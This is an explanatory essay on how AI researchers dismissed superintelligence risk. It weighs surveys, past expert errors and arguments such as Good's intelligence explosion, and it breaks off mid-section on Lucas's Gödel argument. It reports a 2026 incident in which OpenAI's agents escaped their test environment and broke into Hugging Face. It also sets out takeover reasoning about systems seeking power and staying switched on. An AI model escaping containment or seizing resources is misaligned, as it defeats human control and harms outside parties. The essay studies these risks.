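# Why AI researchers dismissed superintelligence risk, and what past expert dismissals of new technology imply for AI timelines

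## What was dismissed, and the argument from past mistakes

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "at some stage" we should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this passage among the earliest of its kind. Since then, many AI researchers have called the prospect impossible, too remote to matter, or harmless. Their critics have often replied that eminent scientists dismissed flying machines and nuclear energy just as confidently, shortly before both arrived.

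Two well-known AI researchers argued about this in November 2014. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) on the website Robohub. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning, the technique behind the recent progress, could recognize pictures of cats but gave a machine no understanding of what a cat is and no goals of its own. A Roomba cleans the floor without knowing that houses or people exist. Brooks thought that building a machine with intentions, and with enough understanding of people to outwit them, would take thousands of scientists and engineers, and most likely centuries.

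Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered within days in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online discussion around Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that the idea that makes something possible may come hours after an authority calls it impossible, rather than centuries later, as Brooks suggested. He granted that this proved nothing about AI, but he thought a convincing argument that the chance of disaster is more than infinitesimal is enough to justify concern.

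Brooks and Russell were partly discussing different risks. Brooks denied that *malevolent* AI was anywhere near. Russell worried about a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, which would not require malice.

### The terms

Superintelligence risk is the risk that a superintelligent machine escapes human control and causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Russell's account starts with the objective that a designer gives the machine. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective covers only *k* of them, a system that optimises hard will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values, because those values don't count in its objective. For example, a machine told only to maximise a factory's output has no reason to leave water in the river outside. A machine can also achieve almost any objective more easily if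 it stays switched on and controls more resources, so a capable enough system would tend to seek both. The philosopher Toby Ord adds in *The Precipice* (2020) that it would also be a catastrophe if humanity survived but permanently lost the power to choose its own future.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. The term is used loosely, and Ord, for example, applies it to machines that surpass people as well as to machines that equal them. Surveys of researchers tend to use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead, which now usually means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A 2013 survey defined it less strictly, as machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording, so a claim that human-level AI is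 fifty years off means little without a definition. In a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, researchers put a 50% chance on HLMI within 44 years. Others in the same survey, asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, gave a figure of 121 years.

A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, and it is best given as a probability for each date. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) reports that the median answers in the 2013 survey were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on making advanced AI safe.) Quoting only the middle date omits most of that forecast, including the chance of early arrival, which a worried person would care about.

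The last term is recursive self-improvement: AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which may speed up progress.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of that idea comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
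2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends most on its third step, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, then a machine that is better than people at design can make something better than people can make, and therefore better than itself. The same goes for its successor. Chalmers also points out that Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that we can compare the intelligence of different systems and that somebody or something will use the capacity to build better machines. A war, a ban or lack of interest could break the chain. The four steps also don't determine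 how fast this happens, and each improvement could take longer than the one before.

Good was not quite warning against ultraintelligent machines. As Gizmodo noted, writers who quote the passage usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine *early*. They also usually leave out the condition on his best-known line, that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), complained that Good did not pursue the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

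Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, and people who distrust AI forecasts may fairly hold that against him as a forecaster, but the mistake doesn't weaken the four steps, which are about what happens once the machine exists. How soon AGI comes and how soon superintelligence follows are separate questions, so a person can expect AGI to take a long time and superintelligence to follow it quickly.

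### Four claims that people run together

Someone who "dismisses superintelligence" could be making any of four claims. Each of these invented speakers makes one of them and refuses the others:

- It is impossible. "No machine will ever outthink us at everything. If I'm wrong we would be in terrible danger, so I'm glad somebody is checking."
- It is very far off. "Give it three hundred years. It could well kill us when it comes, and we'll need most of the three hundred to get ready."
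- It would not be dangerous. "I expect it within ten years and I expect it to do as it's told, though people should go on testing that."
- It is not worth studying now. "It may come in twenty years and it may be lethal. But nobody knows what sort of machine it will be, so today's research on controlling it is guesswork."

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set off the debate of 2014, was the most prominent person worried about superintelligence, yet he had longer timelines than the field. He thought the researchers in the 2013 survey were too confident that HLMI would come this century, and that a 10% chance of it still not existing in 2075, or even 2100, was too low. His position makes sense if making AI safe takes a long time. As MIRI put it, learning that AGI is 200 years away would be little consolation if safe AGI were 250 years away.

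The argument from past mistakes applies to some dismissals of superintelligence risk but not others. Rutherford was wrong about whether people could extract energy from atoms. His mistake is relevant to claims that a technology is impossible or distant, but not to claims that it would be safe. The story of Rutherford and Szilard therefore gives no reason to change their view to a researcher who expects superintelligence soon and expects it to be harmless.

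### Dismissal and low probability

A dismissal here means a confident public rejection that gives a possibility no practical weight. Giving the possibility a low numerical probability does not count as a dismissal. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

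Fermi built the first reactor within four years, so he often appears on lists of experts who got it wrong. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, doubts that he belongs there. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and this may have been that one time. To know whether Fermi's probabilities were any good, we would need many more of his forecasts, chosen without regard to whether they failed. But the phrase "remote possibility" was too vague to plan around, because a listener who heard it without a number could not have told whether he meant one chance in ten or one in a million.

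Chalmers was sceptical in the same way as Fermi. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put its chance before 2100 at somewhere over one half, an estimate people can plan around. Brooks dismissed the concern. He offered no probability for the next few hundred years, told everybody to relax, and called worrying about intentionally evil AI an immense waste of time.

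### The argument from past mistakes

Russell, Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, have all answered the dismissals by pointing to earlier ones. None of them sets the argument out in numbered premises, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI experts largely dismissed superintelligence risk.
2. Their reasons did not justify that confidence.
3. Experts in other fields have wrongly dismissed technologies that soon arrived.
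4. AI experts forecast their own field no better than those experts forecast theirs.
5. So the AI experts' dismissal deserves little weight.

The critics disagree about how widespread the dismissal was. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), described a great deal of effort going into "various forms of denial". But the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) had already listed many prominent AI researchers who were worried, in response to press reports that real ones weren't, and Ord calls concern about the risk "not at all a fringe position". It is awkward to argue both that experts dismiss the risk and that many of them worry about it, because the more experts share the worry, the less dismissal there is to explain and the more natural it becomes to cite expert opinion instead of discounting it.

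Alexander's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell as having "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. Brooks's essay gives a reason that doesn't support his confidence. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI and concluded that nobody knows when it will come, but he also told readers that it would most likely take centuries. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction.

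Sotala made this point without relying on the history of physics. Once you have examined a researcher's reasons, Rutherford's mistake adds little to your assessment, whether you found them good or bad. Past mistakes like his matter most to outsiders who cannot judge the reasons themselves and have to decide how far to trust the researcher.

Bostrom thought AI experts had a poor record of forecasting their own field. People who said that machines would "never" do this or that kept turning out to be wrong, but in his view practitioners more typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world. That record undermines a confident "soon" as much as a confident "centuries", and believing the opposite of what an unreliable forecaster says doesn't produce a good forecast.

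Yudkowsky draws the strongest conclusion of the three. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. If so, an expert's sense that AGI is distant is almost no evidence that it is. It is even weaker evidence when the expert works outside the leading project, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know, and the rest of the field has only average knowledge. Yudkowsky applies this to optimists too, and doubts that anyone can usually predict the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead. He also expects no sign short of AGI itself to settle the matter, so people can't rely on waiting for one.

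Yudkowsky suspects that experts who confidently predict long timelines have no model of progress at all. His evidence is a conference panel whose famous members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, there was an unexpectedly big advance on these problems, though it did not reach 80%. This is only one panel, described by the man who asked the question, and the prediction still stood when he published his account. One would also expect silence from people who had a rough model of their field and knew how rough it was.

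Russell makes a narrower claim, that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity". He does not argue that expert opinion is uninformative, and his argument does not require a sudden leap in ability. Alexander reads him as defending a weaker proposition than Bostrom's, that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point be smarter than people, and maybe we should worry about that.

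Ord makes the modest version of the argument. He writes that when eminent scientists confidently denounce a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, "but not to bet our lives against it", because their track record isn't good enough. An expert's dismissal may lower the probability, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero when the stakes are this high. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement is about what counts as caution. At a 2015 conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, everyone agreed to make "conservative assumptions" about progress, but half meant allowing for slow progress and half meant allowing for the danger arriving quickly.

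Yudkowsky's conclusion needs much more support than Ord's. It holds only if experts sound about equally dismissive whether a technology is two years away or fifty, and a few famous mistakes cannot establish that. Ord's argument requires only that confident dismissals are sometimes wrong. Aird thinks the famous cases are less clear-cut than Ord and Yudkowsky make them look, and were probably picked because they suit the point, but he strongly agrees with Ord's conclusion.

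## How far AI researchers dismissed the risk

The argument from past mistakes rests on the premise that AI experts largely dismissed superintelligence risk. Its proponents usually support this premise by quoting a few famous researchers. The quotations show that some experts dismissed the risk, but only surveys can show how many did, and the surveys are much less one-sided.

### The statements

The earliest dismissal in the usual collections dates from 1950 and is an objection Turing expected people to raise, not one made by an AI researcher. In the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence, he called it the "heads in the sand" objection. People who raise it find the idea of thinking machines so frightening that they simply hope such machines can never exist. This amounts to claiming that superintelligence is impossible without giving a reason. Turing thought it too insubstantial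 to need refuting, and he suspected that it appealed most to intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more highly than other people do. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) still included it in a catalogue of about three dozen objections to worrying about AI.

Turing thought the danger was probably distant but still a proper cause for anxiety. In a 1951 BBC talk he called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, a longer horizon than almost any modern sceptic's. In the passage from the same year about machines taking control, which Alexander reprinted on Slate Star Codex, he predicted "great opposition" from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because people would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

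AI researchers came closest to an official position in 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had convened a panel to consider public worries about losing control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy quotes the panel as reporting "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" (a point at which machines outrun human understanding), and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". But its members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

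The word "overall" covered some disagreement. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher, chaired the group that discussed long-term control. According to an account that Slate Star Codex reproduces, he thought machines might out-think people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Horvitz doubted that the virtual receptionists of the day could grow into something that takes over the world. In a reporter's paraphrase, he compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he also said the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios was "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". Horvitz thus treated the risk as unlikely but did not dismiss it, much like Fermi, who gave his remote possibility ten per cent.

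Most of the well-known dismissals date from the few years around Bostrom's book. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In the same remark he said that killer robots might exist in the far future. He claimed that the problem was very far off and that nobody should spend time on it yet, but he left open whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The press made him sound more scornful. In a profile contrasting him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, one reporter wrote that "you can practically hear him facepalming".

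Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI lab, described questions about the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Asked to clarify, he said the risk was still worth studying. However remote the prospect of an AI uprising, "we still need to think about it" and prepare safeguards, he said, as bioethics panels did before genetic engineering became common. He was blunter in 2023, when he dismissed the danger itself and not only its timing, telling the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

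Brooks went further than Ng or LeCun did in those years. His 2014 essay put the danger centuries away and called worrying about it a waste of time. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued instead that superintelligence would not be dangerous merely because it was intelligent. The writer Ramez Naam quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) as saying that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni's argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Yampolskiy notes with some surprise that Etzioni had been an early leader in AI safety.

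The strongest dismissal came in the 2016 first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford. Its panel of AI researchers and other scholars found no cause for concern that AI was an *imminent* threat to humankind, and few people worried about AI would have disputed that. But the panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell later remarked that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. If he is right, the dismissal most like Rutherford's "moonshine" came late and was unusual. Researchers much more often said that superintelligence was a long way off and that there was no need to work on the risk yet.

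This evidence doesn't show what the researchers who gave no interviews thought, and the people best placed to guess disagreed. McAllester wrote on his blog that "most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence", which supports the premise that AI researchers dismissed the risk. Russell found that senior people who had never shown concern in public privately thought the issue was very serious. Both men were describing colleagues they happened to talk to.

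### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to settle the matter by asking. In 2016 he wrote to the 193 Fellows of AAAI, a group of senior researchers whom the society elects for sustained contributions to the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

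| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

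Etzioni had not asked the researchers whether superintelligence was a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed this out in their November 2016 reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the 54 people who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted one of the field's best-known worriers as an expert who saw no threat. It would have counted Bostrom the same way, because his timelines were also long. Dafoe and Russell observed that the same numbers would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They added that Bostrom's book owed its influence to its explanation of why a superintelligent machine might do great harm, not to its survey of dates, and complained that Etzioni had ignored that explanation.

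Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the main point. A researcher who answered "more than 25 years" could have meant 2045 or 2900, and gave no view on the danger or on when to start preparing. Their alternative headline has a smaller problem of the same kind, since picking a date range doesn't mean a researcher thinks superintelligence is inevitable. Someone who thought it would probably come in the 22nd century, if it came at all, had no better option than "more than 25 years".

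One result in the poll does support the first premise. Twenty of the 80 Fellows, a distinguished group, chose "never". People tell the Rutherford stories to answer this kind of flat denial. But only a quarter of the sample gave that answer, and most of the Fellows sampled were long established in their careers by 2016.

### Asking about danger directly

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts put the question that Etzioni had left out to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the two later rounds. Respondents assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad effect.

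| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share who wanted society to give safety research higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

A median of 5% means that half the respondents gave a figure at least that high, but the answers varied widely. In 2022, 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and 25% put it at zero. That 25% is the best available estimate of the share of researchers who dismissed the risk, in the sense of giving it no weight. About the same proportion of the Fellows told Etzioni that superintelligence would never come, which is a different claim.

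In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents were optimistic on balance and also saw a real possibility of catastrophe. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many respondents could truthfully say that they expect AI to turn out well, but readers would learn very little from this about how much risk they saw.

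The AI Impacts responses also help explain why Etzioni's poll could look so different. A researcher with the typical 2016 forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2061, would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and so counted as unconcerned, even while giving a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Opinion on the intelligence explosion had also moved a long way from the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism", unless the panel was atypical. Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be right in its main points. In 2022 and again in 2023, the median respondent thought it about as likely to be right as wrong. Respondents thus found the idea credible, but when asked about it in other ways, they mostly expected it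 to take longer. Their median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years.

### What the wording does

Survey answers about small probabilities of enormous events are unreliable. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people failed to control the AI, and the median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggested that chance might explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Either way, the difference between 5% and 10% in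 these surveys isn't meaningful.

Grace and colleagues report a similar range for 2023. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A headline could therefore report either a majority or a minority of researchers, but even 38% is far more than "hardly any".

Some critics object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens human survival. The article also discussed effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. The movement's critics say that such speculation distracts people from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

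The objection about framing has some merit. A person who has never thought about extinction may feel that zero is a rash answer and politely write a small round number like 5%. But the objection works less well against the other results. Respondents did not have to say that safety research deserves higher priority, and the share who said so rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 while the median probability of disaster stayed at 5%. If politeness explained the whole effect, we would not expect it to be larger in one year than in another. Many respondents may, however, have wanted more work on ordinary safety problems and not been thinking about extinction when they answered.

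### Who answers

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who did may not be representative. People who find a subject important are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. This selection effect, called response bias, can make a view look more common than it is.

About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded. The lower figure for concern is the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They make up 5.7% of everyone contacted (0.38 × 0.15). The true share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from 5.7%, if no nonrespondents shared that view, to about 91%, if all of them did.

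Extreme cases like those are not very believable. In a moderately unfavourable case, only 10% of the researchers contacted held the worried view, but then 57% of the worried researchers must have answered the survey, against roughly 10% of everyone else. If worried researchers were instead twice as likely as others to answer, the true share would be about 23%. A bias of that size seems quite possible. It would reduce the share from two in five to nearly one in four, which is still large for a risk that experts supposedly dismiss.

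Grace and colleagues checked for bias by comparing groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. In 2023 they also added four publication venues to the two used in 2022, and researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones. These checks help, but neither can rule out the bias that matters most here, which is that worried researchers may have been more likely to respond within each group.

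Etzioni's response rate was much higher, at 41%, but his 80 Fellows represent the field less well in another way, because a society elects Fellows for work they have already done. In 2016 many of them were known for work on methods that came before deep learning, whereas AI Impacts sampled people who were publishing at the time, including many young researchers. Which sample is better depends on whether expertise means long experience or knowledge of the current technology.

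Yampolskiy would choose a third population, the AI safety community. He argues that expertise in building AI isn't expertise in making it safe, much as knowing everything about cement doesn't qualify a person to decide where a building's emergency exits go. He therefore lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the objections he attributes to bias, and measures scepticism against what he calls the AI safety community's consensus. The distinction is fair, but the consensus is weak evidence. People mostly join that community because they already think the risk is serious, so we would expect them to agree whether or not they were right.

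A weaker form of the same selection may affect AI researchers as a whole. One reader of Alexander's 2015 list compared them to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since people who are optimistic about finding something are more likely to enter the field that looks for it. Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that this argument is reasonable as long as the same person doesn't also dismiss worried outsiders as ignorant, because making both arguments rules out trusting anybody on the question.

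### What worries researchers most

The largest survey so far, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, universities and government in more than 90 countries. In one question, researchers said in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, which seems at first to support the premise that AI researchers dismissed the risk. The team, based at University College London, titled its summary on Responsible AI UK *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered that the survey suggests not.

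The 3% brought up extinction without being prompted, so the objection about framing does not apply. O'Donovan and colleagues also complain that surveys which ask for probabilities of catastrophe mask the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. They found that researchers and the public agree to a surprising extent about which risks matter, and they want policymakers to focus on the harms that both groups already care about.

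Asking researchers for their greatest worry is different from asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about the house, but most have fire insurance. Similarly, a researcher may think there is a 5% or 10% chance that AI causes human extinction and still name disinformation as their greatest worry, because disinformation is already here. The 3% in the UCL survey and the 38–51% in the AI Impacts survey could therefore both be true of the same people.

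The UCL result shows that very few researchers think of the risk first, not that 97% of them dismiss it. This is evidence against the claim that the profession is gripped by fear of extinction. It also fits an older complaint that the field gave the subject little attention even when its members would admit the possibility if pressed.

Outright denial also looks like a minority position in a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025). In that survey, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed may have thought AGI possible but not inevitable, so at most 24% of respondents thought it impossible. Four in ten said that developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead.

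### Lists and signatures

An article in *Popular Science* told readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" do not fear superintelligence creeping up on them, now or in the future. In May 2015, Alexander answered it and other articles with a list on Slate Star Codex. He named ten living researchers, all professors at good universities or respected scientists in industry, and added Turing and Good. Besides Russell and McAllester, the ten included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward).

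The list was enough to refute the claim in *Popular Science* that nobody was worried. It is weaker evidence of worry about risk, because Alexander included anyone who had made strong statements about either an extreme risk from superintelligence or a singularity coming soon. Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon, qualified by predicting that robots would surpass people by 2050, but he welcomed the prospect and regarded the robots as our heirs. The list also doesn't show what proportion of researchers held these views, because a list of ten names could come from a field where half the people agreed with them or from one where only ten people did.

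Alexander thought the two camps were closer than the articles suggested. In his reading, both agreed that a couple of bright people should probably start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but the sceptics stressed the second point and the believers the first. This fits LeCun and Horvitz, whom he quotes, quite well, but it doesn't fit Brooks. It is also out of date, because some of the believers have since asked for much more than this.

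In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who had recently become much more worried. LeCun and Ng did not sign. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that many of the field's leading experts who signed were independent of the industry, and argues that their warnings therefore deserve to be taken seriously. Independence matters because some people suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

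Three years later, 1,171 employees of the AI companies wrote in their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that there is "a real risk" that AI development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They were concerned that the automation of AI research, or recursive self-improvement, could cause this. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic. The Meta signature is a noticeable change, since LeCun once led the company's AI lab. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, added that the leading labs would soon have AI that outdoes the most capable humans by nearly every measure of intelligence. A day after publication, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatures had passed 1,200.

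The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development. This is less than asking for a pause, so a person could sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet. Their reasons also differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Christian Ryan of Anthropic cited "the liberties of the free world". Not all of the signatories are researchers, and there is no record of why some company employees declined to sign.

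Still, these people work for companies that are competing to build the technology. Yampolskiy had argued that people in the industry would be unwilling to admit that their products might be unsafe because their livelihoods were at stake, and compared them to tobacco company representatives. Many of them have now admitted it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported this shortly after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. The incident led OpenAI to pause part of its development.

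Concern outside the companies appears to have grown too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. "Slowing or stopping" covers both a modest delay and a ban, and a researcher may want either because of concerns about jobs or misuse. But few people who give superintelligence risk no weight would ask for a slower pace now without some other strong reason.

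### How much of the premise survives

Many of the AI experts whom the public heard from between about 2009 and 2016 largely dismissed superintelligence risk. The AAAI panel doubted the danger, the AI100 panel doubted that superhuman machines were possible, and Ng and Brooks told people not to spend time on the problem. Anybody who followed the subject through newspapers in those years would reasonably have concluded that the profession had investigated the risk and found no reason to worry.

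AI researchers as a group did not dismiss the risk in any year when a large number of them were asked about it. Since 2016, the typical respondent has given a small but not negligible chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Correcting for response bias could cut the share who are worried by about half, but that share would still not be small. The evidence for earlier decades is much thinner. Respondents to the 2013 survey of timelines put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, but some of them came from AGI conferences, whose participants already took the idea seriously. Nobody has comparable figures for 1975 or 1995, and McAllester's impression that most academics dismissed the whole subject may well be right for those years.

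Prominent researchers publicly dismissed the risk, and perhaps a quarter of their colleagues agreed with them. Someone who says in 2026 that there is nothing to worry about because a famous researcher said so in 2015 is relying on that researcher's judgement, and it is fair to ask how good such judgements have been. But that person can't appeal to the field as a whole, because the median estimate among researchers surveyed in 2023 was about a one in twenty chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

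## The reasons researchers gave, and the replies

A reason for dismissing superintelligence risk can be sensible without justifying the dismissal. Showing that superintelligence is harder to build than Good supposed makes it less likely, but a dismissal is justified only if the argument brings the probability close to zero.

In his 2021 survey, Yampolskiy sorted the objections into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
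|---|---|
| Priorities | It is too far off; present harms matter more |
| Technical | Superintelligence is impossible; we can turn it off; machines have no drive to survive |
| AI safety | Safety research can't start until the machine exists |
| Ethical | A smarter machine would be kinder; the smarter beings should win |
| Bias | Most AI researchers aren't worried; talking about it could cost the field its funding |
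| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent the problem; ordinary research will solve it |

Yampolskiy criticizes the views he catalogues. He compares them to climate-change denial, proposes ways to make them less common, and finds it hard to see how an intelligent person could read the best literature and stay unconvinced. In a longer 2023 survey, he and Vemir Ambartsoumean grouped the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", and so assumed that every objection was mistaken. Both surveys are useful as lists, but many of their replies are only a sentence or two long.

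Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took three arguments from opinion pieces and interviews, set each out in numbered premises, and tested the premises. They warn that their reconstructions may not match any one critic's views. They aren't neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

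### Impossibility: Gödel's theorem

The most technical argument that machines can't match people comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions together with rules for proving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent (it never contradicts itself) and strong enough for simple arithmetic, it has a true sentence that nobody can prove within it. The sentence amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". If it were provable, it would be false, and the system would have a false theorem. So it is unprovable, which makes it true.

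Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so whatever it can assert about arithmetic corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, there is a true sentence that the machine can't produce.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

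An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine, but the improved machine would have its own missing sentence, and Lucas could point to that one.

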